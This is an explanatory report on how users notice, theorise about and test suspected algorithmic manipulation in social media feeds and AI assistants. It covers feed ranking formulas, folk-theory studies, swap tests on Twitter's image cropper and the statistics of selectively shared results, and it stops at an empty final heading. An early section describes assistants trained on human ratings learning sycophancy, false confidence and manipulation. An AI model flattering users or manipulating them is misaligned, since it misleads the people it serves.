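# How ordinary users notice, test and talk about suspected algorithmic manipulation

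## What is algorithmic manipulation, and what can a user see of it?

Algorithmic manipulation is influence by an automated system that escapes or bypasses the user's judgement. Definitions differ on whether it must be intentional. Ordinary users may suspect it in two kinds of software. A recommender system chooses and orders what each person sees, as in a social media feed or a list of suggested videos. An assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, answers questions in conversation using a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce more. Some users of both believe that the software is steering them, burying their posts or telling them what they want to hear. Whether they could confirm this depends first on how these systems work.

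### How a feed puts posts in order

Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, divides the work of a social media feed into four stages. Software first removes or flags posts that break the platform's rules. It then narrows the rest, possibly millions of posts, to about 500 that might interest the user. Next, it scores each of these by how engaging it is likely to be. Finally, it adjusts the order, for instance so that one account does not fill the top of the feed.

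Engagement here means anything measurable that a user does with a post, such as liking it, sharing it or lingering over it. Statistical models estimate the probability of each action, mostly from what this user and similar users did before. The platform multiplies each estimate by a weight and adds up the results. Brown gives a simplified formula, in which Pr stands for probability and dwell time is the time a user spends on the post:

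Value = 1 × Pr(like) + 3 × Pr(comment) + 10 × Pr(share) + 4 × (expected dwell time) − 6 × Pr(fake account) − 7 × Pr(low-quality news) − 10 × Pr(clickbait)

Suppose the models estimate that a user has a 10% chance of liking an angry political post, an 8% chance of commenting on it and a 5% chance of sharing it. For a friend's holiday photo, the estimates are 40%, 5% and 1%. If we ignore the other terms, the political post scores 0.84 and the photo 0.65, so the political post appears first even though the user is four times as likely to like the photo. She can see the order of the posts but not the probabilities or scores behind it.

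Real systems follow the same pattern at a larger scale. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) examines the recommender code that the platform X published in 2025. X's system gathers about 1,700 posts, a model predicts 15 kinds of engagement for each, and a weighted sum of the predictions gives the base score. However, all 30 ranking weights are set to zero in the published code, and X loads the real values from outside the release. A reader can therefore learn which actions X predicts, but not how much weight it gives each one. PPC Land, a trade publication, reported a newer release on January 20, 2026 that uses technology from the language model Grok. The project notes from xAI, Grok's developer, still describe the final score as a weighted combination of predicted engagements.

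*Bonsai* (2025), a paper on personalised feeds, describes ranking by engagement as consistently better than chronological order at holding people's attention, but often in conflict with users' explicit goals. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of young adults, compared feeds that participants had ordered themselves with an engagement-maximising one. The participants' own feeds differed from it even more than randomly ordered feeds did. This gives suspicions of manipulation a real basis but doesn't prove them, since people often click on things they would not choose on reflection.

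### How an assistant learns from ratings

To build an assistant, developers first train a language model on a large body of text, including novels and internet writing in which people manipulate one another, and the model can learn to imitate this manipulation. A later stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback, uses people's judgements of the model's answers. According to Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, developers fit a reward function, which estimates how far people would approve of an answer, and then adjust the model so that its answers score highly.

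Approval is a stand-in for quality, but raters can approve of poor answers. A rater who cannot check an answer may approve of it because it sounds confident. Carroll and colleagues mention this as a possible reason why language models often sound authoritative when they are wrong. Ratings could also reward models for agreeing with the user, a tendency researchers call sycophancy.

### The output that the user never sees

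Claiming that a feed steered someone means comparing what she saw with what she would otherwise have seen, and her screen shows only the first. The right baseline for this comparison is also disputed. Carroll and colleagues list several options without the recommender: a random selection, the newest posts first, a competitor's system, or no platform at all. A feed might seem to steer her heavily compared with one of these baselines and hardly at all compared with another.

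Even researchers with good data have to estimate what users would have seen under a different feed. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello, 2026) models the Italian public debate on Twitter from 2018 to 2022. One part of the model estimates which posts each user saw, and another estimates whether the user would retweet a post after seeing it. This separation let the researchers simulate a chronological feed without changing users' retweeting habits. In the simulation, users spread their attention over more sources and audiences became less segregated, while engagement fell modestly. However, the model infers what people saw from what they retweeted, and it overstates segregation even before the feed is changed.

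Bekavac and Mayer note that the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one recommender option that does not rely on profiling. European users can switch to this option for a rough comparison with their usual feed. The comparison is useful, but the user sees the two feeds at different times, and it doesn't show why a particular post appeared yesterday.

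A user of an AI assistant can collect many answers by asking again, rephrasing the question or opening a new conversation, but they all come from the same trained model. She cannot compare them with the answer it would have given if the people who rated its answers during training had preferred bluntness, because that answer does not exist.

### Definitions of manipulation

Much of the recent debate starts from *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019), which holds that "manipulation is hidden influence". On this account, manipulating people means intentionally and covertly influencing their decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if its target is not conscious of it and could not easily become so. Manipulation therefore differs from rational persuasion, which openly offers reasons for the other person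 to weigh, and from coercion, which openly removes every acceptable option but one. Deception is a form of manipulation, because planting a false belief is one way to influence somebody covertly.

These authors worry about digital platforms because platforms can both detect a weakness and act on it. They cite a 2017 newspaper report on internal Facebook documents that described the company's ability to tell when teenagers felt "stressed" or "insecure". Facebook said that it had never used the information to target advertisements, but did not deny that it could.

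The definition requires intention, which is hard to apply to software. A feed can learn to exploit anger even if nobody at the company wanted it to. Carroll and colleagues focus on manipulation of this kind, which the designers did not intend, and break the concept of manipulation into four questions.

Carroll and colleagues first consider incentives. A system has an incentive to influence people in some way if doing so raises its reward in training. An incentive does not guarantee the behaviour, since the system may lack the data or capacity to learn it, so they also consider intent. They say a system has intent if it behaves as though it were planning how its action affects its objective, a definition that makes no claim about a machine's mind. There is no agreed way to measure this. They define covertness as the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change their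 behaviour, beliefs or preferences. For harm, they consider testing whether the person would have been better off had the system not acted, which again requires the missing comparison. They think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation but leave open whether the other three are.

Philosophers do not agree on what manipulation is either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), revised in March 2026, sorts most accounts into three families, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. Each has trouble with some familiar case. Nagging and guilt trips, for example, are hard to miss, yet most people would call them manipulative.

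### Error, bias, persuasion and plain ranking

Many complaints about algorithms concern errors or bias rather than manipulation. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) describes a team whose image-captioning system turned out, after launch, to label mosques and synagogues as "churches". The labels were false, but they exploited nobody's weakness, so this was an error. The paper also recounts how the researcher Sweeney searched for her own name on Google and saw an advertisement linking it with an arrest record, which led her to audit the advertising system for bias. Bias is unfair treatment, and a system can treat people unfairly without influencing their judgement.

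An assistant that advises against a loan and sets out the interest payments is using persuasion, because it tries to change the user's mind with sums she can check. X's 2025 code does plain ranking when it drops every post older than 48 hours before scoring the rest. The rule changes what everyone sees, but it selects posts by age and doesn't exploit a weakness in the reader.

In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a recommender that maximises engagement might lead users into a long video series because people dislike abandoning something they have already put hours into. They keep watching after they have lost interest. The system increases engagement through a known flaw in human decision-making, and the viewer probably does not notice.

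Such cases can look identical on a user's screen. An angry post at the top of a feed could come from a system that has learned to exploit anger. Carroll and colleagues point out that it could also come from ordinary supply and demand, since people write and share angry posts without much help. They do see some evidence for the first explanation in the fact that platforms have had to deliberately demote angry and clickbait content.

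### Can anyone notice a hidden influence?

If manipulation must be hidden, a user who notices it seems to refute her own complaint. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, objects on these grounds to defining manipulation as hidden influence. Under that definition, a car salesman who plays on a buyer's pride manipulates the buyer only as long as the buyer fails to see through him, although the salesman behaves the same either way. Klenk also worries that the definition encourages governments to educate the public when they should be restraining the manipulators.

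Klenk also describes cases in which the target is aware of the influence. Marianne, a moderate Republican, believes that Twitter's algorithm favours emotionally charged posts, and she knows that the radicals she follows want to provoke her. She still comes away from Twitter more resentful. Klenk counts this as manipulation by the radicals and leaves open whether the algorithm manipulates her too.

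Susser and colleagues regard an influence that the target sees through as a failed attempt at manipulation. But their definition requires only that the target could not *easily* become aware of the influence, so users may still discover it with effort. Someone can miss an influence the whole time they are scrolling and find it afterwards by comparing feeds with a friend or repeating a search from another account. The definition therefore gives reason to doubt that users can catch manipulation as it happens, but little reason to doubt that they can find it later.

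Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. The manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and doesn't care whether the chosen method reveals any reasons for it. A feed ranked by engagement seems to fit, since the scoring formula above doesn't take reasons into account. So does a lot of harmless design, and Klenk accepts that manipulation in this sense is often permissible. How often users' suspicions are correct therefore depends largely on the definition. Many are true under Klenk's, though few of those are alarming. A true suspicion is a serious charge under the definition from Susser and colleagues, but proving it takes evidence about intentions that users rarely have.

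Researchers also cannot settle the point by asking people whether they noticed anything. Carroll and colleagues warn that people may misunderstand how a system works, and that the question can prompt them to say yes.

### Three suspicions

Users' suspicions take three forms, and the evidence within reach differs for each.

One suspicion is that the system steers what a user sees. The user can see her own feed but has nothing to compare it with. Published code may not help her find out. The code X released in 2025 includes an optional feature that labels posts by political leaning, with a programmer's comment that the label does not affect recommendations. Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the code that contradicts the comment, but they could not establish what services outside the release do with the label.

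Another is that the system suppresses what I post, for example through shadowbanning, a cut in visibility that the platform does not disclose. The evidence would be in other people's feeds, which the poster cannot see. She sees only her counts of views and likes, which fall for many reasons. X's code contains a label named "DoNotAmplify" but not the rules that trigger it. The code also lowers the score of any reply shown to someone who does not follow its author, to about 56% of its original value under the default settings. A user with low reach cannot tell from her numbers whether this general reduction or a label is responsible. Suppression also fits the definitions above poorly, since it affects what the audience sees rather than what the poster decides.

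The remaining suspicion, mostly about assistants, is that the system slants what it tells the user. The user can see the whole answer and check its facts elsewhere, but she cannot see why the system gave that answer. Checking facts may not reveal a slant in emphasis or tone, because every sentence may be true.

### Folk theories and audits

Users who suspect manipulation have some idea of how the system works. Researchers call this a folk theory, an informal and often incomplete explanation. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) contrast it with a mental model, a representation that lets a person predict what a system will do with a given input. Folk theories are broader and may include beliefs about the company's motives.

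When users act on a suspicion, they may begin what Shen and colleagues named an everyday algorithm audit: they detect, try to understand or question harmful behaviour in the course of ordinary use. A formal audit, by contrast, is a planned test that researchers, journalists, regulators or the company itself design and run. Shen and colleagues list five kinds, following an earlier scheme by Sandvig and others:

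- Code audit: the auditors read the system's source code and design.
- Noninvasive user audit: researchers survey users about their experiences and infer how the system operates.
- Scraping audit: researchers send the system repeated queries and record how its output varies with the conditions.
- Sock puppet audit: researchers create fake accounts with different traits or habits and compare what each receives.
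- Crowdsourced audit: researchers hire people online to carry out set testing tasks.

Almost all published work studies systems from the outside. Bekavac and Mayer cite a 2025 review of 176 audit studies, only one of which had inspected source code.

Most of this research also tested for harms other than manipulation. Audit studies in the social sciences are field experiments that measure discrimination, as *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (2021) recounts. Shen and colleagues stay close to that tradition, defining auditing as testing whether a system is socially harmful, for instance by producing unequal outcomes by race, class or gender. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), a review of the field, counted 21 studies of discrimination, 7 of misjudgement and 29 of distortion, such as partisan slant or false information in search results. The distortion studies are the closest to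 users' suspicion that a system is steering them.

The methods of bias audits apply to manipulation better than their findings do. Showing that a system serves two groups unequally nearly establishes bias, whatever the mechanism, but a charge of manipulation also needs evidence of how the output affected someone's judgement. Two fake accounts can show that a feed offers men and women different job advertisements, but they can't provide that evidence because they have no judgement to bypass.

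## How do people come to suspect an algorithm?

People have to know or guess that an algorithm exists before they can suspect it. In the mid-2010s, many daily Facebook users did not know that software chose which of their friends' posts they saw.

### Users who did not know about the filter

Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]*, recruited 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois, using quotas to keep the group close to the US population in gender, age, race and socioeconomic status. To find out who knew that Facebook filtered the feed without giving it away, the researchers asked each person to imagine that a friend named Sarah had posted a public story, and to say whether it would appear in their own feed. Twenty-five of the 40 (62.5%) did not know that the feed left anything out, and expected to see Sarah's story.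 They thought that they missed friends' posts because they scrolled too fast or visited too rarely.

The team then used FeedVis, an application it had built, to show participants what they had missed. FeedVis collected up to a week of posts from the pages of all the participant's friends and listed them beside the posts that Facebook had put in the feed. Posts that had reached the feed had a blue background, so the hidden ones stood out in white. Another view grouped friends by the share of their posts that had reached the feed, from "rarely shown" (at most 10%) to "mostly shown" (at least 90%).

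Fifteen of the people who had not known about the filter were very surprised, and one compared the experience to waking up in *The Matrix*. Eleven discovered that they had misjudged their friends by attributing the filter's effects to them. Seven of them had assumed that certain friends didn't post, and a few thought that a friend had left Facebook. Some participants had believed that a friend chose not to show them things, perhaps because of a political disagreement or because the two were not close.

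Nineteen participants, including some who already knew about the filter, expressed dissatisfaction or anger. Missing posts from family and close friends upset them most. Nine said it was not Facebook's place to decide what they saw. But the anger often faded during the session. When the researchers let participants rearrange the results, they moved 43% of their friends to a different group but only 17% of the posts. Twenty-one of the 40 came to appreciate the filtering because so many hidden posts did not interest them.

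Two to six months later, 30 participants answered a follow-up by email. Twenty-four were at least as satisfied with the feed as before, and six were less satisfied. One woman had stopped using Facebook because she felt it had lied to her. Another felt "less snubbed" when a post got little response, because they now knew that many friends had never seen it. The study had no control group, so these changes may have had other causes.

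The 62.5% figure reflects the period when it was measured. *Middle-Aged Video Consumers' Beliefs About Algorithmic Recommendations on YouTube* (Alvarado, Heuer and colleagues, 2020) cites another early study in which fewer than a quarter of regular Facebook users knew about the filtering. The 18 YouTube viewers interviewed for the paper, aged 37 to 60 and living in Belgium, Costa Rica and Germany, generally knew that YouTube had a recommender system but had a limited grasp of how it worked. *Adaptive Folk Theorization as a Path to Algorithmic Literacy on Changing Platforms* (DeVito, 2021) studied 25 LGBTQ+ social media users in the United States in 2019, and all of them had at least a basic awareness of algorithms.

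These later studies suggest that awareness has grown, but they can't show by how much, because Alvarado and colleagues chose highly educated viewers and DeVito chose people with strong reasons to care about who saw their posts. The early figures may also be too low. DeVito notes an argument that researchers overlooked people who sensed that something was sorting their feed but could not describe it.

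### What sets off a suspicion

Most of the 15 participants who already knew about Facebook's filter had worked it out for themselves. Twelve had noticed that they saw far more of some friends than of others. Seven had reasoned that hundreds of friends must produce more posts than one feed could show. Three had heard about the filter from other people or the news. Some had found out in more than one of these ways.

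People who used Facebook actively were more likely to know that it filtered their feed. All seven participants who managed a Facebook page or group knew about the filter, and they mentioned that Facebook told them how many people each post had reached. Years of membership, number of friends and the share of posts that Facebook hid made no noticeable difference to whether people knew. Eslami and colleagues conclude that people need active engagement to discover an algorithm on their own. Awareness may also explain some of the active use, since someone who knows about a filter has more reason to change the settings.

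Many suspicions begin when something people expect doesn't happen. DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues (2018), in *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds*, interviewed 28 young adults about the platform on which they posted most. One recalled a boyfriend mentioning that he had not seen a particular post. He explained that Facebook filtered posts by how often people "liked" each other's, and the participant concluded that the site probably filtered everything that way. People expect partners to see what they share, so they are more likely to wonder why a partner missed a post than why a distant acquaintance did.

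People with no firm expectations may accept a system that works badly. *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart* (Springer and Whittaker, 2018) cites research in which users judged even random output to be moderately accurate.

Looking at another person's screen can reveal differences that a user would never see alone. One of the 28 interviewees had an Instagram "Explore" page full of weightlifting videos, while a brother's page mixed cats with professional wrestling. The brother had once liked a post featuring a wrestler, and the participant inferred that Instagram chose posts based on past likes. But both pages were filtered. A few of Eslami and colleagues' participants made a more telling comparison by visiting friends' own pages, where they found posts that had never appeared in their own feeds.

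Suspicion can also follow a sudden change. DeVito gave the 25 participants seven weeks of exercises, including a "scavenger hunt" for changes they had noticed over the previous four years. Everyone described a change to a visible feature, and all but three described a change in how a platform automatically sorted, distributed or moderated posts. They often confused the two kinds of change. When DeVito asked specifically about algorithmic changes, slightly under half of the answers were about visible features.

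One participant, who was getting far fewer reactions than five years earlier, wrote, "Algorithm must have changed or my friends don't get on as much?" Either could explain the drop. DeVito counted every change that participants perceived, whether or not it had happened, so the results don't show what platforms did.

A news story can make people suspect an algorithm before anything changes on their screens. In February 2016, BuzzFeed News reported that Twitter would replace its chronological timeline with one that an algorithm ordered by relevance. Angry users responded under the hashtag #RIPTwitter. For *Algorithms ruin everything*, DeVito, Gergle and Birnholtz (2017) collected 102,827 English-language tweets from the protest. They describe the report as false because Twitter did not make the change.

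The researchers coded 10,050 of the tweets by hand and trained software to classify the rest. In the hand-coded set, 68% were negative and fewer than 1% were positive. The hashtag would have attracted critics, but the researchers also searched two hashtags that people often used to praise Twitter and found almost no support there. Among tweets that expressed a reaction, 31% conveyed general anger. Another 13% named something valuable that the change would damage, such as following live events. These users objected to losing what they expected of Twitter, though their timelines had not yet changed.

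Advice from other users also prompts suspicion. Of the 28 interviewees in the 2018 study, 89% drew on their own experience of the platform, and half combined it with outside sources such as friends and articles. Those who relied only on outside sources all had web skills below the group's average. One participant tagged friends freely on Facebook until a friend called to complain and explained that tags made posts visible to friends of friends.

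Advice may seem to confirm a theory without adding much evidence. The participant whose boyfriend had missed a post already suspected that likes and comments mattered, and she took his explanation as confirmation, though he had got the idea from a Reddit post.

### What users believe the algorithm does

The folk theories that researchers find depend partly on how they ask. Rader and Gray (2015) analysed written answers to a survey question about whether Facebook showed people every post their friends created. Alvarado and colleagues summarise the six beliefs they identified:

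- Nothing filters the feed.
- Posts are missing because friends have restricted who can see them.
- The feed does not show what users prefer unless they intervene.
- The feed is responsible for posts that users miss.
- Patterns in the feed that break users' expectations show that something is at work.
- An algorithm filters the posts.

People who hold the second belief have noticed missing posts but, like some of the FeedVis participants, suspect their friends.

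Users gave more specific theories in interviews. *First I "like" it, then I hide it* (2016), a later paper by Eslami and others, reports interviews with 40 Facebook users before, during and after they saw alternative displays of their feeds. One interface included "seams", visible hints about how the algorithm worked. The researchers identified ten folk theories. In DeVito and colleagues' summary, many of the theories were that the feed favoured the people and kinds of content a user engaged with. Others were that Facebook tried to balance different types of friends or posts, and one was that the selection was random.

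The #RIPTwitter tweets were vaguer. Of the hand-coded tweets, 2,321 expressed a theory. Users described the algorithm as an unspecified outside force in 778 of these, only as the opposite of a chronological timeline in 713, and as working just like another platform in 113. In the rest, they named a basis for choosing posts: popularity in 270, Twitter's own priorities in 266, and a guess at what the user would find relevant in 181. The difference may be weak evidence of how much each group understood, because short tweets about a rumoured system leave little room for detail and nobody asked these users to explain further, as an interviewer would have.

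In their 2018 interviews, DeVito and colleagues used a card-sorting exercise to bring out participants' whole theories. The interviewer wrote each factor a participant had mentioned on a card, and the participant arranged the cards to show how the platform chose an audience for posts. All the participants combined several sources of information in their theories. One believed that Instagram favoured celebrities and verified accounts because it made money from them, and that it also boosted people who had not posted for a while. The first idea came partly from assumptions about the company, and the second from getting more likes after a break.

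French and Hancock (2017), in *What's the Folk Theory?*, asked 3,375 people for metaphors, then used two more surveys to group these into broader theories about Facebook and Twitter. Cotter (2022), in *Practical knowledge of algorithms*, lists the four theories: a "rational assistant" algorithm that serves the user, a "transparent platform" where nothing filters the feed, an "unwanted observer" that collects data for the company's benefit, and a "corporate black box" that is opaque and hard to control.

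Many of these theories contain no accusation. Someone who thinks Facebook shows her more posts from friends whose photos she likes has a theory of ranking, and may be happy with how the ranking works. Lee, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2022) describe TikTok users who saw the algorithm as reflecting their identities back to them, and call this an "algorithmic crystal". A folk theory comes closer to a charge of manipulation when it adds a motive, as the "unwanted observer" does. Such charges were uncommon even in the #RIPTwitter protest, where only 126 of the hand-coded tweets mainly accused Twitter of making the change for money.

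### How a theory changes or survives

DeVito sorts folk theories into four levels of complexity. At the simplest level, a user knows only that some system is at work, which one participant called "internet magic". At the next level, the user thinks the system has a specific effect, such as choosing which posts appear. More complex theories list several factors, for example the number of likes and the closeness of a friend. The most complex arrange these factors in order, sometimes as if-then rules. A more complex theory tries to explain more, but it isn't necessarily more accurate.

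Users usually start to revise their theory of how a platform works when the platform seems to stop behaving as the theory predicts. They look for information, adjust the theory and change how they post, and the response to their next posts may start the process again. People with simpler theories mostly watched and waited before making small changes, and some gave up. Those with more complex theories rearranged the factors in them. One participant believed that social media connected people with others like them, then noticed influencers' posts crowding a feed. They decided that influencer status now counted for more, and changed their own network to signal that they weren't interested in influencers.

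Some people change their theories more readily than others. In the 2018 card-sorting study, the interviewers offered extra cards with factors participants had not mentioned, such as location or trending topics. They rated 60.7% of participants' theories as malleable and 28.6% as rigid, and could not classify the rest. One participant with a malleable theory tripled the number of factors in it. Another asserted a theory as fact but called it a guess when challenged. Among those with rigid theories, one rejected every new card and another accepted only cards that fitted the existing theory.

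People with rigid theories relied mainly on their own observations and little on outside sources, so others had fewer chances to correct them. But the cards were only suggestions, and the interviewers gave no evidence for them, so a participant who trusted her own observations over a card was not necessarily being stubborn.

Some theories last because they are useful. A student from India wanted friends at home to see photos of life in America, but the photos got little attention. While searching Instagram for news of a soccer tournament, the student noticed that the results seemed to depend on hashtags and began adding them to posts. The photos then got more attention from the intended audience. DeVito and colleagues considered the theory "good enough" because it worked, whether or not it was correct. Judging theories this way makes false ones hard to correct. If a creator posts every evening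 because she believes that the algorithm rewards it, and her audience is online in the evening anyway, her success will keep seeming to confirm the wrong explanation.

Users also interpret changes to a platform according to what they think it is for, which DeVito calls its perceived "spirit". Many participants regarded Tumblr as a place for queer people to explore their identities and saw its ban on adult content as a betrayal. For many of them, the ban affected how they judged the platform afterwards.

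Most users who felt that a platform had betrayed its purpose used it less or left. A few with complex theories about the algorithm stayed and tried to counteract it. One participant, who believed Facebook now favoured close contacts, looked up neglected friends and liked their old posts. Section 3 covers users' deliberate tests.

### Theories that creators trade

People who earn money from their posts have more reason than most to work out how an algorithm behaves, and they often do it together. In *Managing visibility on YouTube through algorithmic gossip*, Bishop (2019) studied beauty vloggers, who make videos about make-up and similar subjects. She defines algorithmic gossip as theories and strategies about recommender algorithms that people develop socially and share to make their visibility and income more reliable. This gossip leads vloggers, for example, to upload often and make conventionally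 feminine beauty videos, in the hope that YouTube will recommend them more.

Bishop argues that gossip can reveal how algorithms work and have worked. Creators who compare their channels can see when views fall across many of them, which is harder to blame on one dull video. Gossip also reflects grievances. Cotter recounts that the vloggers shared beliefs that YouTube's algorithm discriminates, and that they used gossip to learn about changes the platform had not explained.

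Some people sell such theories. Bishop's *Algorithmic Experts* describes self-styled experts who sell creators advice on becoming visible on YouTube and avoiding "algorithmic invisibility". Their income gives them a reason to sound certain and to keep creators afraid of invisibility, even when the evidence is weak.

Shared political aims can shape a group's theories in a similar way. BreadTube is a loose network of left-wing YouTubers and their audiences, formed partly to oppose far-right videos. Cotter read the community's online discussions and interviewed 20 members in research conducted mostly between January and May 2020. The community's website accused far-right creators of exploiting "profit-driven algorithms" to spread hate. Members therefore came to YouTube's algorithm already believing that profit drove it. This belief gave them a reason to watch closely which videos it promoted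 and a ready explanation when left-wing videos did badly.

### Identity and experience of discrimination

An algorithm selects the videos each user sees on TikTok's main feed, the For You Page. Karizat and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Folk Theories and Identity*, interviewed 15 TikTok users in the United States about this feed. Participants believed that the algorithm suppressed content related to marginalised identities, including those based on race and ethnicity, body size, disability, class and LGBTQ identity, as well as content linked to political and social justice groups. The researchers call this belief that the algorithm filters out certain kinds of people the "identity strainer theory".

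Two later studies describe related experiences on TikTok. *Why Can't Black Women Just Be?* (2025) builds on the strainer theory with the experiences of Black femme creators, and finds that the platform placed them into controlling narratives. *We're not all construction workers* (2024) draws on interviews with 19 Latinx users and a survey of 59. Participants had worked to build feeds that affirmed their identity, but those feeds kept being interrupted by negative content, including violence and stereotypes. A viewer who did not recognise the stereotypes might not have noticed a pattern in the same videos.

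DeVito gives a reason to expect this difference. According to feminist standpoint theory, people whom a social structure disadvantages are well placed to see features of it that others overlook. Higher stakes also make people more attentive. A queer user who has not come out to her family risks rejection if the wrong relatives see a post, so she pays close attention to who reacts. She also has precise expectations about who will see her posts, so the platform can violate them in more ways.

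People who have faced discrimination offline may consider it as an explanation when a post fails. They may recognise discrimination online sooner than other users do, but they may also mistake an ordinary fall in views for it. DeVito's study and the interviews by Karizat and colleagues focused on how participants understood platforms, and neither measured whether participants noticed more real suppression than other users would have. Section 5 covers how often such suspicions prove correct.

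### When someone explains the algorithm

A company may not be able to settle users' suspicions by explaining its system. Springer and Whittaker tested how an explanation affects people's theories with the E-meter, a program that rates the emotion in a piece of writing. Users wrote at least 100 words about a recent emotional experience while a gauge moved between negative and positive. The program added up the emotional associations of individual words and ignored their context. Its ratings were off by an average of about 16 points on a 100-point scale.

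One version of the E-meter showed only the overall gauge. The other also coloured each word by its contribution, which revealed nearly everything about how the program worked. In a first study, 12 students used the E-meter while thinking aloud. Some who had seen only the gauge were confused, and one wondered whether it responded to tone of voice or was fake. The coloured words reassured another student, who could see that the program had misread a sentence about a best friend's arrest because it counted "best friend" as positive.

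For a third student, the explanation had the opposite effect. This student had assumed the program compared the number of positive and negative words, but the colours did not seem to fit that theory, and it began "falling apart".

The second study randomly assigned 41 people recruited online to one version or the other. The researchers measured the gap between each person's own rating of the writing and the rating they thought the program had given. With the gauge alone, people judged the program more accurate the more it agreed with them (a correlation of −0.90 between disagreement and perceived accuracy). With the coloured words, this relationship almost disappeared. Compared with similar users who saw only the gauge, people whose expectations the program had violated thought better of it, and people who broadly agreed with its rating thought worse of it. One user had written "I was not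 thrilled" and saw that the program had counted "thrilled" as strongly positive.

Both versions used the same model, so the explanation changed people's opinions without making the program more accurate. The stakes were low, and participants could compare the ratings with their own feelings, whereas users of a feed have no equivalent check. If the effect carries over to feeds, an explanation could calm users who suspect a platform and unsettle those who had been content, whether or not the platform was manipulating either group.

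## How do users test a suspicion, and what do their tests show?

Users who distrust a company's explanation, or never received one, can test the system themselves by changing a photograph, a setting or an account and seeing whether the output changes. A 2020 case shows how much such tests can reveal and how hard it is to rule out every other explanation.

### Swap tests on Twitter's image cropper

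In 2018, Twitter, now called X, began using a new system to crop photographs so that previews in the timeline would have a consistent size. According to Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021), the system used a saliency model, trained on recordings of eye movements to predict what people will look at first in a picture. The model scored every region of a picture, and the software placed the crop around the highest-scoring point.

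In September 2020 Colin Madland, a white PhD student, tweeted that Zoom's video-calling software had failed to recognise a Black colleague's face and had erased him from the call. Madland posted an image of the two of them, and Twitter's preview showed only Madland, according to The Irish Times' *Twitter apologises for its 'racist' image cropping algorithm*. Shen and colleagues suggest that he may have noticed the crop because he was already thinking about racial bias in software.

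Madland then posted the same picture flipped from left to right. This was a swap test, which repeats an input with one feature exchanged to see whether the output changes. If Twitter had kept the same side of every wide picture, the flipped version would have shown his colleague. It showed Madland again, so position could not explain both crops.

On September 19 the programmer Tony Arcieri put Mitch McConnell, a white senator, at one end of a long image and Barack Obama at the other. The preview showed McConnell whichever end he was on. Some users suggested that McConnell's red tie explained the result, since Obama's was blue. Arcieri swapped the ties, and McConnell still appeared in both previews.

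PetaPixel's *Twitter's Photo Cropping Algorithm Draws Heat for Possible Racial Bias* (2020) describes a further test in which Arcieri inverted the image's colours, and the preview showed Obama instead. According to Engadget's *Twitter has 'more analysis to do' after algorithm shows possible racial bias*, the inversion made skin colour a "non-issue". But inverting an image changes all its colours, including those of the background, as well as the contrast between each face and its surroundings. The test showed that colour or brightness affected the crop, but not which part of the picture was responsible.

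The tie test was more informative because it changed only the ties. Swapping McConnell for Obama changes more than skin colour, since the men also differ in age, hair and expression, and their photos differ in lighting. Engadget mentions a user, Kim Sherrell, who got Obama into the preview with a higher-contrast smile, so skin colour alone did not determine which man the preview showed.

Other users varied the background, the number of people and the range of skin tones, and some tried cartoon characters and dogs. Section 4 covers how they worked together.

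Swap tests are easier to control when the input is text. Shen and colleagues describe a computer engineer who noticed that Google Translate translated the Persian for "condolences" as "congratulations" when the message was addressed to people of certain countries, such as Lebanon. Anyone can test this by changing only the country's name in the sentence. If the rest of the translation changes, the country's name must have affected it, though the test doesn't show how the system came to work that way.

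### A controlled test that pointed the other way

Vinay Prabhu, a researcher who studies algorithmic bias, tried to remove the differences that made the politicians hard to compare by using the Chicago Faces Database, a public collection of portraits with similar lighting, expressions and face positions. Gizmodo Australia reported that Twitter's previews showed the Black face in 52 of 92 images.

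If the cropper had been equally likely to show either face, Prabhu should have seen about 46 Black faces. Chance alone would produce a result at least six away from 46, in either direction, about one time in four. His test therefore did not establish a preference for Black faces, and it was too small to rule out a slight preference for white ones.

Gizmodo Australia contrasted this result with the "sheer volume" of contrary evidence from informal experiments. That volume is weaker evidence than it looks, because people choose which experiments to share.

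### Why ten out of ten can mean very little

Suppose a cropper is equally likely to show either of two faces. A user tries ten pairs of photographs, each with one white and one Black person, and all ten previews show the white person. The probability of this is (½)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. If she were the only person testing, she would have good reason to suspect the cropper.

If 1,000 people each try ten pairs, on average about one of them will get ten white faces out of ten, and the chance that at least one person does is 62%. Someone who gets a perfect run has more reason to post it than someone who saw five or six white faces, so readers see the perfect run without the other 999 results.

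If 1,000 people each ran ten trials with a fair cropper, the chance that at least one of them would get the white face all ten times is 62%. If the cropper slightly preferred the white face and showed it 52% of the time, the chance would be 76%. Because these chances are so close, readers can learn very little from a post reporting such a run about whether the cropper is fair or slightly biased.

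More posts don't solve the problem if people still choose which results to share. If everyone who saw at least eight white faces posted the result and nobody else did, about 55 of the 1,000 people would post with the fair cropper. White faces would appear in 82% of the previews across their posts, even though each person had reported her own results honestly.

If everyone reports their results, the same tests can reveal a preference too small for any one user to detect from ten pictures. A fair cropper would show about 5,000 white faces in the 10,000 previews. The standard deviation, which measures how far the total typically strays by chance, is the square root of 10,000 × ½ × ½, or 50. A cropper that showed the white face 52% of the time would produce about 5,200, four standard deviations above the number expected from a fair one. A fair cropper would reach that total about once in 30,000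 attempts.

This calculation assumes that the results are independent, and in real tests they often aren't. Twitter's cropper gave the same picture the same crop every time, so any randomness came from the choice of photographs. A hundred people posting the same image of Obama and McConnell would have produced only one independent result. By PetaPixel's count, users retweeted Arcieri's original post more than 76,000 times, which spread his evidence but added no new results.

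### What Twitter's own analysis found

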